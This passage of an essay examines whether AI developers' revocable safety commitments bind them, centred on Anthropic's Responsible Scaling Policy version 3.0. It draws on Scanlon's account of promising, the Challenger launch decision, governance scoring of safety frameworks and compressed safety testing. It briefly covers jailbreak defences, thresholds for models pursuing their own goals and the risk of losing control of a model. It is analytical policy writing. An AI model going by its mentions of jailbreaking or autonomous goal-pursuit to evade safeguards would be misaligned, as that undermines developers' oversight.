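None of the three companies admitted a breach in these cases. Anthropic did admit finishing a round of tests three days late in 2024, but that admission did the company very little harm.

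### What a revocable commitment is worth

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can repeal any that trouble him, and concluded that no one is bound by an obligation he owes only to himself.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, made much the same objection to Anthropic after it published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026. In his view, a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He argued that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea, because otherwise they would rewrite the policy. He thought Anthropic should have told people from the start that the policy described its current intentions.

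Habryka had a personal reason to care because he believed Anthropic had gone back on an earlier understanding that it would not push forward the state of AI capabilities. When he asked its employees about this, he says, they told him more than a dozen times that the safety policy, unlike any vague earlier promise, was an explicit commitment that would bind the company even if it was later tempted to break it.

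He gave a public exchange with Evan Hubinger as an example. Hubinger replied that he had been answering a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. He had pointed out that it did, and had not said that the policy could never change. Hubinger is right about what he was answering, but a listener could easily assume that a clearly stated condition for pausing would not change.

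Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later worked on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended the revision. He had always expected a new kind of risk policy to change drastically, and his early writing had mentioned escape clauses in case a less careful competitor was close to building a more capable model. He thought a commitment to pause unilaterally had never been a good idea, and he wished the first version had looked less like one.

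Habryka complained that Anthropic employees other than Karnofsky had never told him the commitment depended on what competitors did. At most, they had said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned what an effective one looked like. He had no complaint about what Karnofsky himself had said over the years.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon offers an account of promising in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that helps to locate the disagreement. For Scanlon, a promise binds because of the assurance it gives to another person. Put roughly, A owes it to B to do something when:

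1. A has intentionally led B to expect that A will do it unless B agrees otherwise.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A meant to provide that assurance, and has good reason to believe that it succeeded.
4. Each knows these things about the other.

If A has promised B to do something, A must do it unless B consents to A not doing it or there is some special justification for not doing it. A cannot release itself from the promise, even by following an orderly procedure for changing its mind. On this view, approval by Anthropic's board could not by itself end a promise the company had made to someone else.

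It is unclear to whom Anthropic made the promise. Most members of the public have never heard of the policy, so it can hardly have assured them of anything. The promises at Seoul were more plausibly made to governments, which asked for assurances and received them. Habryka fits the conditions well, because he wanted assurance, asked for it repeatedly and, by his account, got it. Employees who joined Anthropic partly because of the policy would fit too.

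Another critic of version 3.0 said that many people had relied on the old commitment, including when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also asks how far Anthropic broke promises or benefited from people's reactions to them.

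Anthropic's best defence is to dispute that the first condition was met, since its policy had always stated that the company could revise it. If A leads B to expect only that A will do something unless it amends its policy by a stated procedure, A breaks no promise by amending the policy that way. The defence therefore depends largely on what Anthropic led people to expect, and its written policy and its employees' conversations seem to have created different expectations. It is also unclear whether an employee's remarks can bind the company. Hubinger's forum profile carries the usual notice that his comments do not represent Anthropic's positions.

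Scanlon also describes two weaker duties that may fit the case better. The first is to take due care not to lead others into reasonable but false expectations when relying on those expectations would cause them a loss. The second applies to someone who has already led others into such expectations, deliberately or through negligence. That person must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss, and a timely warning may be enough. Anthropic's position looks weak on the first duty, given what Karnofsky wished about the first version. It did better on the second by announcing that it was dropping the commitment, although the warning came too late for anyone who had already taken a job because of that commitment.

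Most of the people the commitment was supposed to protect were never given any assurances. A shunter who steps between the wagons gives up a protection that was mainly his own, and arguably he is entitled to, but Anthropic's executives cannot give up a stranger's protection against a biological weapon on the stranger's behalf. Under Scanlon's account of promising, the stranger has no claim here, but may well have a stronger one on other grounds, such as the ordinary duty not to expose people to serious danger.

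A company can avoid some of this trouble by stating in advance what would release it from a commitment. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anyone relying on the commitment can read these terms beforehand, but OpenAI still decides whether they are met and can rewrite them.

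A revocable commitment may still be worth something. Karnofsky says that the original aim never depended on ironclad promises. He expected companies to work hard to avoid the embarrassment of falling short of a standard they had publicly set for themselves. If he is right, a company that drops a commitment still faces some consequences, and outsiders should ask how serious they are. They do not look very serious for a change of this size, announced with an explanation and followed by a few weeks of criticism.

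### The Challenger launch decision

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a back-up, should have sealed the joint, but the morning was very cold, and cold rubber is slow to spring into place.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the *Challenger* disaster suspecting that NASA managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. She explains in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that she changed her mind because much of what had looked like rule-breaking, including decisions to waive a formal restriction on launching, turned out to be allowed by NASA's own procedures. She found managers and engineers with the authority to decide what counted as acceptable damage, rather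 than frontline operators defying a manual.

The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring. The people responsible for the joint at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed them, ran tests and calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal. They also noted that a second ring sat behind it, and they classified the erosion as an acceptable risk.

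Erosion became common in 1984. In January 1985, after an unusually cold spell, gas got past a primary ring altogether. On a flight that April, a primary ring in another joint failed to seal and the gas eroded the back-up as well. Marshall then placed a formal constraint on further launches and waived it for each flight that followed. Vaughan found the same sequence again and again:

1. The engineers saw a sign of possible danger.
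2. They officially acknowledged that the risk had increased.
3. They reviewed the evidence.
4. They officially accepted the risk, often by widening the range of damage that they regarded as normal.
5. The shuttle flew, and its safe return became evidence for the next review.

She called this the normalization of deviance and attributed it to three causes. The group's earlier decisions became precedents that were awkward to overturn. Everyone at NASA had learned to treat tight budgets, tight schedules and some remaining risk as ordinary parts of engineering. And some information about the joint was lost as it passed up the hierarchy, so senior officials saw conclusions without the doubts behind them.

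The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the joint on the coldest previous flight. The forecast was in the high 20s (around −2°C). Managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation, pointing out that gas had also got past an O-ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers withdrew to talk privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. They reversed the recommendation. According to Vaughan, the engineers lost partly because their case didn't meet the standards of quantitative proof that the group had always set for itself.

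Her study supports a version of the warning reading in which nobody has to break a rule. If competent people can follow procedure and still end up with a disaster, it is not very reassuring that an AI company has revised its framework properly and complied with every version.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that by stressing culture, Vaughan lost sight of power, because managers who wanted to launch used their power to overrule engineers who did not. Vaughan does not deny the pressure to launch, but she thinks it worked mainly by shaping what people saw as reasonable. That influence is difficult to separate from deference to the boss.

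Allan McDonald, the senior Thiokol manager at the launch site, refused to sign the launch recommendation. He maintained that Thiokol had qualified the boosters only down to 40°F (4°C). If he was right, the launch was closer to a rule violation than Vaughan allows.

Hindsight is also a problem, because *Challenger* was chosen as a case after it ended badly, and NASA accepted many other anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle. The loss of *Columbia* in 2003 supports Vaughan's account. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, and the investigators drew explicitly on her work. But two disasters in one agency are weak evidence of how often a tolerated anomaly leads to an accident.

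The comparison fits some of the AI cases better than others. When Anthropic dropped its promise in version 3.0, it argued, among other things, that the promise made little sense unless competitors made it too. Even if that is a bad reason, the change was not normalization in Vaughan's sense, because it did not happen as a result of staff growing used to a warning sign.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex comes closer because of how the company dealt with uncertainty. According to the engineers, the managers in the pre-launch discussion in effect asked them to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. OpenAI was cautious on cybersecurity and treated the model as High because it could not rule out that it was. On long-range autonomy it reversed the burden of proof, going without the safeguards because it did not yet have evidence that the model had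 the ability. OpenAI itself said that the tests it would have needed did not exist.

NASA kept flying after gas reached a back-up ring, but after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its training and required stricter isolation for code written by its models.

### Who writes, follows and judges the rule

Thiokol at least had to certify that its boosters were ready, and a NASA centre reviewed the certification before passing it upwards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and five colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, found that AI companies put far less of this division of work in writing. Its 65 criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

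One criterion was whether the company has an executive whose job is to manage risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing such a position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who check whether a company does what it has committed to do. The median for risk governance as a whole was 20%, although a company that adopted the best current practice on every point would have scored 75%.

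The wording of the frameworks also gives companies discretion. Most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and it is often unclear who makes the final decision or who could veto it. Several measure their own risk relative to competitors' risk. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards weaken across the industry, since each company could cite the others as justification. No company scored above 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Unless a company states that level, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision has raised it.

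These scores measure documents, so a company would get no credit for a careful risk officer it never mentions, and it could score well while ignoring its own text. Even so, the results show to what extent the same company writes the rule, is bound by it and judges compliance. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI wrote the requirement, decided what it meant and found that it had complied, whereas a nurse who overrides the barcode scanner has at most one of these roles.

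Unlike a frontline worker, a company is not a single person, and its executives face some internal checks. When Lovely asked what a commitment meant if Anthropic could retract it without public scrutiny, the spokesperson objected that there was a defined process. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to account. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, which OpenAI promises to investigate.

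These bodies can restrain a company only as far as their members are willing to refuse it. According to TIME reporting cited by Lovely, Anthropic's trust was due to appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024. The following May, the company's website still listed only four directors. OpenAI's advisory group is made up of the company's own leaders, and it agreed that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

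Staff may matter more from day to day. Karnofsky describes colleagues at Anthropic who often responded to proposed safeguard changes by pointing out that the company would have to explain them in its next public report. Such reminders constrain the company, but they depend on having people whose job is to raise them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

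## When a commitment is called unworkable

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the strongest case for the lenient reading, that a loosened commitment probably shows the rule was bad. Anthropic announced the change openly and defended it at length, arguing, much as the shunters did, that nobody could have kept the old rule and still done the job. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had pushed for it inside the company for about a year and defends it with enthusiasm, whereas many of its other supporters were resigned to it.

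### What version 3.0 changed

Under earlier versions, Anthropic implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks at an acceptable level. In the new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The main changes were these:

- Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause on its own.
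- It turned stronger future safeguards into recommendations for the industry. One is security at level 4 of a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. At that level, state-backed hackers should be unable to steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
- It kept its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever competitors do.
- It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.
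- It promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. Anthropic will grade its own progress towards them but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development or release in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads in building a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches them. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

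Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has a close competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. It wrote in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

The old promise also had an exception. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up recklessly. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and allow itself to lower them if competitors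 fell short, whereas under version 3.0 it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### The argument for the change

Put together, Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's run roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can tell clearly when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.
2. One company cannot build the safeguards for the higher thresholds by itself in the time available.
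3. An unreachable target with a heavy penalty attached distorts how a company assesses risk and plans its safety work.
4. A company that pauses alone loses ground to less careful ones, which may leave the world no safer.
5. So Anthropic should replace the promise with targets it can reach and candid reports on the risk that remains.

Anthropic gives biology as its example of an unclear threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests it can run, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the evidence remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models appear before such studies finish. Karnofsky calls this a grey zone and expects companies to spend a long time in it. He thinks a company that paused there would look alarmist and would mostly encourage its competitors.

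The claim about safeguards draws on a RAND report about protecting model weights. RAND's highest security level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers even when stealing the weights is a top priority for them. RAND describes this level as "currently not possible" and expects reaching it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so heavily that the effect would be similar.

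He also says the prospect of a pause put people at Anthropic under enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track, because they knew that declaring a threshold crossed could do the company great damage. He does not think they made any unreasonable calls. He says planning suffered too, because staff had to choose between long shots that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

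Anthropic's last premise is that if one developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the one that stopped will lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky adds that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw.

Anthropic had left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, so it could have avoided the problem more quietly by defining them in a way that made compliance easy. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy. That counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found such a change much harder to object to.

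### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky still credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, that is, to trick into giving answers their developer has tried to block. Researchers gave priority to new filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to make the models resist jailbreaks. Then people all over the company had to build the filters into its products, keep their cost down and deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked. Many of these people had other priorities, and he believes the work would not have succeeded without something very like the policy. He is less sure that it was worth all the effort.

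He gives the policy a mixed review on security. It led Anthropic to hire and build more, but also to concentrate on a few measures, such as limiting how fast data can leave its systems so that a thief could not quickly copy a model. He worries that duller, more general security work got too little attention as a result. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought it required protection against theft by sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time they had. In May 2025, the month it first applied the standard, Anthropic amended it to exclude theft by such insiders.

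He concludes that a target should be ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

There is some early evidence for this approach. By 2 April 2026, within six weeks of version 3.0, Anthropic had met two goals on its new Roadmap by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a harder goal, which was to develop by January 2027 an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. The company built an automated system, compared it with bounty programmes that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

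That is a real achievement, but Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result, and it may have finished early because the target was too easy. Karnofsky says only that robust defences against jailbreaks "turned out" to be achievable, so staff may not have known this in advance. A company that had limited itself in 2023 to targets its staff knew they could hit might never have set that one.

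### Comparing Anthropic's reasons with a shunter's

Frontline workers also face unclear thresholds. Nurses sometimes found that a smudged label would not scan, and the sensible remedy was a better label, since the patient still needed the check. Anthropic has no equally easy remedy because better tests of dangerous capabilities may not exist yet. It could still take precautions when unsure, as it did when it applied the ASL-3 protections. That was manageable, but at the next level caution might have meant stopping for years. Ambiguity therefore seems to have been a problem for Anthropic mainly because of what caution would have required.

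The ambiguity also remained after the rewrite. Readers of version 3.0 could not tell whether the threshold for automated research meant doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant the rate of progress. In version 3.4, it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools.

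Anthropic's position is most like that of the shunter with the short coupling when the safeguards it committed to are out of reach. But Anthropic could always have kept its commitment, either by having the safeguards ready or by stopping. The shunter could also have obeyed his rule by leaving the wagons uncoupled. His rule was unworkable because British Rail had given him the job of coupling them.

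Whether Anthropic's commitment was unworkable depends on what Anthropic's job is. A rule that might stop it for years is unworkable if the job is to build the most capable models, but stopping might be a way of doing the job if the job is to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic believes it cannot keep risk low well without also building the most capable models, because its research and influence depend on staying at the frontier. That may be right, but many of the company's critics dispute it. Nobody assigned Anthropic the job of building the models, whereas British Rail assigned the shunter his.

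Karnofsky's point about distorted assessments fits frontline experience best. Workers who expect punishment for a violation tend to keep quiet about it, and a company that must stop when it reports a danger has a similar reason not to find one. Letting an outside party decide whether the model has crossed the threshold would remedy this without changing the stopping rule. Karnofsky wants outside review but considers it experimental, and Anthropic is still working out which organisations could do it. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might act as reviewers. Version 3.0 requires outside review only for a highly capable model whose public Risk Report leaves out important information. Karnofsky concedes that this requirement should ideally apply earlier.

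The argument about competitors has no real counterpart on the railway, because a shunter who refuses to step between the wagons does not make a reckless shunter elsewhere more powerful. The argument is also a different kind of claim, namely that Anthropic could pause but that pausing would do little good or even some harm.

### Four senses of "unworkable"

People who call a rule unworkable may mean any of four things.

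| Sense | In frontline work | In Anthropic's case |
|---|---|---|
| Physically impossible | A shunter cannot fasten a short coupling once the wagons have stopped and moved apart | Security at SL5, for one company acting alone today |
| Impossible in the time allowed | A squadron wants to train before its two-week land request can go through | Protection against state-backed theft within about two years, at the current pace of development |
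| Too costly | A labourer finds protective equipment uncomfortable | A pause in development that might last for years |
| No longer wise | The emergency procedure on Piper Alpha sends people into the path of a fireball | A pause that hands the lead to less careful companies |

Physical impossibility is the best excuse, but Anthropic has a weaker claim to it than the RAND quotation suggests. RAND was describing SL5, while the old policy's security standard for the next level, ASL-4, corresponded to SL4, according to GovAI. Reaching SL4 may also be beyond a single company in the near future, as Karnofsky's account implies, but RAND's remark does not show that.

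Lack of time is a weaker excuse for a company than for a worker. An if-then commitment comes due when a company's models reach a certain level of capability, which happens only when the company trains them. If Anthropic needed four years instead of two to secure its models, it could build them more slowly. A nurse with too many patients has no such option. For Anthropic, "impossible in the time allowed" therefore mostly means that slowing down would cost too much or would be unwise given what competitors are doing.

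The argument therefore rests mostly on cost and wisdom. Neither is a bad reason for changing a rule, but both require judgement, which a short coupling does not. The divers who disobeyed on Piper Alpha also used their judgement, but they were deciding for themselves, with their own lives at stake, while Anthropic has to decide on behalf of a great many people who have no say in it.

### Why cost alone proves little

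A stopping rule is supposed to hurt. The objection to treating cost as a defect can be set out in steps:

1. A stopping rule changes what a company does only when the company would otherwise have gone ahead.
2. A company usually goes ahead because it expects to gain by it.
3. So when a stopping rule makes a difference, following it usually costs the company something.
4. This is true of good stopping rules and bad ones.
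5. So the fact that a stopping rule has become costly does not show that it is a bad one.

If someone thinks a stopping rule is equally likely to be good or bad, and expects either kind to be painful on 95% of the occasions when it applies, learning that the rule is painful should leave their estimate at 50%. On the evening before the *Challenger* launch, the engineers' temperature limit would have meant a delay for NASA, and nobody could have worked out from the delay whether the limit was sound.

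The burden of a commitment should be weighed against the safety it would add. Karnofsky accepts this. He wants the most risk reduction per unit of "business pain", and he argues that a long pause by one company would reduce risk very little. This is a legitimate argument against the old rule, but it depends on predictions about how competitors and governments would react, and people who know the industry well disagree about those predictions.

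It also matters whether a company foresaw the difficulty when it made the commitment. Anthropic says it recognised from the start that one company would probably find some of the later safeguards difficult or impossible, and that it hoped governments would be helping by then. Governments have moved more slowly than it hoped. Karnofsky puts less weight on their slowness, saying that the poor prospects for regulation were already known and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. Anthropic could have learned of the distortions he describes only by working under the policy, but it could foresee the difficulty of the later safeguards.

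The timing is awkward for Anthropic, though it proves little. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. A suspicious reader will think Anthropic moved the threshold as its models approached it, but people also discover a rule's flaws when it is about to apply. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have set a worse example for other companies.

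### A rule that nobody will follow

The best reply to the stopping-rule objection is that even a well-designed rule protects no one if the company will not obey it. Karnofsky does not believe any leading AI company would pause for long, on its own, because of a policy like this. If he is right, the old promise was falsely reassuring. It also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to report less danger than they saw, and governments a reason to think companies were managing the problem.

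GovAI describes three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which by its own account would have meant losing its place at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which is the option GovAI prefers.

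This is convincing as an argument for candour. A government can respond to a high risk that is reported honestly, but it probably won't if it reads a strained finding that the risk is low.

The argument that a commitment is unworkable is much weaker as an excuse for not pausing. British Rail's managers had to plan around other people's behavior when they learned that shunters were standing between wagons, but a company's leaders are predicting their own decision when they say the company would not pause. If that prediction were enough to discredit a commitment, a company could get out of any commitment by being unwilling enough to keep it.

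In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" given what Anthropic is trying to do, and says that abandoning it was right. He also thinks that people should hold Anthropic accountable for breaking its promises.

Events have since tested the prediction that no company will pause. In June 2026, Anthropic was still warning that slowing down alone could backfire (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). On 30 November it delayed its next model by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January (Johnson, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In the essay announcing the decision, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026)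 wrote that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Investors evidently did not expect a short delay to ruin the company. This counts a little against the claim that a company that pauses alone falls behind. It is much weaker evidence about the pause Karnofsky had in mind, which would have stopped development, possibly for years. A company that holds back a release can still train models and use them internally.

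The episode gives some support to both sides. Anthropic paused without a rule requiring it to, as supporters of flexibility said a responsible company would. The pause also showed that a company could pause alone. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. A six-week pause with a rising share price hardly meets that test, although a long extension might.

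### Two assessments of version 3.0

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, were rather negative at first but became more favourable as they studied the details. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a report admitting high risk would get the same attention. This worries them less because they had never thought a pause was likely.

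They were persuaded mainly by the information that Anthropic now promises to publish, especially about models it uses only internally. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is comparable.

They think that Anthropic could have made its commitments more binding without giving up much, for instance by guaranteeing minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or by requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability. They add that if the real problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

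In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz also judges version 3.0 on its merits but is much more critical. His main complaint is that the policy sets no conditions Anthropic must meet before releasing a model. Under the industry recommendations, each developer should have a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but in practice Anthropic will decide whether its own argument is strong. He thinks a company can always persuade itself when enough is at stake. The old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because Anthropic had to provide a safeguard even if it proved expensive, or admit that it had not.

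Mowshowitz also fears that a company with no duty to pause will lose the practical ability to do so. The November delay suggests that Anthropic can still at least hold back a release. But he does not argue that Anthropic should have kept a foolish promise just because it had made one, and he credits the company for abandoning the promise openly instead of waiting to break it quietly.

Despite their different tones, neither GovAI nor Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to stop for long under the old policy. GovAI concludes that Anthropic gave up little and offered useful information in exchange. Mowshowitz thinks the promise was worth having even though Anthropic would probably have broken it, because fear of the embarrassment of breaking it made the company prepare.

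Commenters on Karnofsky's defence of the policy raised other objections. One argued that political will depends partly on the companies, so if competition is forcing Anthropic to give up things that humanity needs to survive, its leaders should say so as loudly as they can. Another observed that no developer is careful by nature. A company that drops its restraints to keep up with reckless competitors may no longer be the careful one, and then it matters less whether it stays ahead.

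A third commenter questioned the claim that no regulation comes close to requiring a pause. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks companies that sign it to proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Companies largely make that judgment themselves, so the code has the same weakness as a self-assessed "strong argument", but it makes Anthropic's old promise look less unusual.

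Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he felt something like grief for the spirit of the policy's first version, though he considers the new one a substantial improvement. He expected too few critics to ask whether the new policy would have good consequences.

### Telling unworkable from unwelcome

An outsider who hears that a company could not keep a commitment can ask the following:

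1. **Was the requirement impossible, or only impossible on the company's schedule?** For Anthropic it was mostly the schedule, which the company partly controls.

2. **What did the company learn that it did not know when it made the promise?** Anthropic learned that thresholds are hard to measure and that the threat of a pause puts pressure on the people measuring them. It already expected the later safeguards to be very hard for one company.

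3. **Would the same reason have justified dropping a good rule?** "It would cost us too much" would justify dropping almost any stopping rule. "It would cost us a great deal and make nobody safer" would not, so the company should have to defend the second half of that sentence with evidence.

4. **Could a smaller change have cured the defect?** If the trouble was that Anthropic's own staff had a reason to overlook danger, outside assessors might have cured it while leaving the promise in place. Anthropic has a fair answer about the difficulty of finding suitable assessors, though that is also a reason to help create some.

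5. **Can the new rule still oblige the company to do something it would rather not do?** Version 3.0 can. Anthropic must maintain its ASL-3 protections and publish reports that may embarrass it. It must delay a model only if it is well ahead or if its competitors are already being careful.

6. **Would the people whom the rule protects have agreed to the change if they had known the facts?** A shunter could have told British Rail that he needed a longer coupling more than he needed another prohibition. Nobody has asked the public a comparable question about Anthropic's policy, and most people would first need to hear that the policy exists.

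## Incentives and time pressure

Nurses who scanned a spare barcode from a sleeve saved a little time on a shift whose length, staffing and patients other people had decided. An executive who loosens a safety commitment may gain much more. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In September, while the company was preparing that sale, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described it as boasting about a $30 trillion market.

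When someone breaks or loosens a rule, the size of their gain affects what an outsider can infer about the rule. A railway shunter who stepped between wagons risked his life to fasten a coupling, so an outsider could reasonably suspect a problem with the rule or the equipment. A company with billions of dollars at stake has a motive to loosen good rules as well as bad ones, so its decision to loosen one is much weaker evidence that the rule was flawed.

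Executives have something to lose too. Staff may resign, customers may object, and a catastrophe would harm them as well. But the company collects the revenue from an early release, while most of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on other people.

### Who sets the deadline

Executives can reply that they also work to deadlines, set by their competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even six weeks is a "very substantial" delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). On this view, executives have little more control over their deadlines than nurses do.

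Delay puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors, but the company still decides whether to accept that. OpenAI and Anthropic both postponed important training in 2026, and both are still competing. In Rasmussen's model of how safe practice erodes, managers supply the pressure to cut costs. Competition explains why executives apply that pressure, but it doesn't put them in the position of the frontline workers who are subject to it.

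An AI company that releases a model early also puts its rivals under more time pressure, whereas a nurse who hurries does not send extra patients to the next ward. Amodei concedes that the leading company speeds up the whole field, but he thinks it can also do the most to move other companies towards safer practice.

The reply therefore works better for a company that is behind. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and a leader cannot easily blame its rivals for a pace it is setting. Karpf is suspicious of the call and would rather society stopped entrusting Amodei with so much power. A company in second place would also be suspect, since it might want a slowdown to catch up.

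Some people inside these companies work to deadlines set by others. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days, and that some people testing its o3 model had less than a week. Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and one told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into a week to meet a launch date, and that it had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began.

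OpenAI denied cutting corners. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published the same month as the Financial Times report, it said that it now improves models more often, that it has built automated tests that can keep up, and that experts still carry out slower "deep dives". Automation can speed up checks that a company already knows how to run, but it is less likely to replace a tester who needs two months to find something nobody had thought to look for. Both newspapers relied heavily on unnamed sources, so it is hard to say how much the testing suffered.

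The lenient reading fits these evaluators well. If one of them skips an experiment because the launch is on Thursday, a manager should look at the launch date before blaming the evaluator. Executives have less claim to that leniency because they chose the date.

### Why a company may drop a pledge that it meant

A company can abandon a sincere pledge even when nothing unexpected has happened. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, 1977) explains how. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will not pay for flood defences there. People build anyway, because they can work out that once the houses exist, the government will do better to build the defences than to let the homes flood.

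Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is best when a government makes it but no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though no new facts have emerged.

A safety pledge can have the same structure. Suppose that the following holds for some AI company (all the numbers are invented):

1. The pledge brings the company 10 in trust from staff, customers and governments.
2. There is a 20% chance that a model will reach the danger threshold, at which point the pledge comes due.
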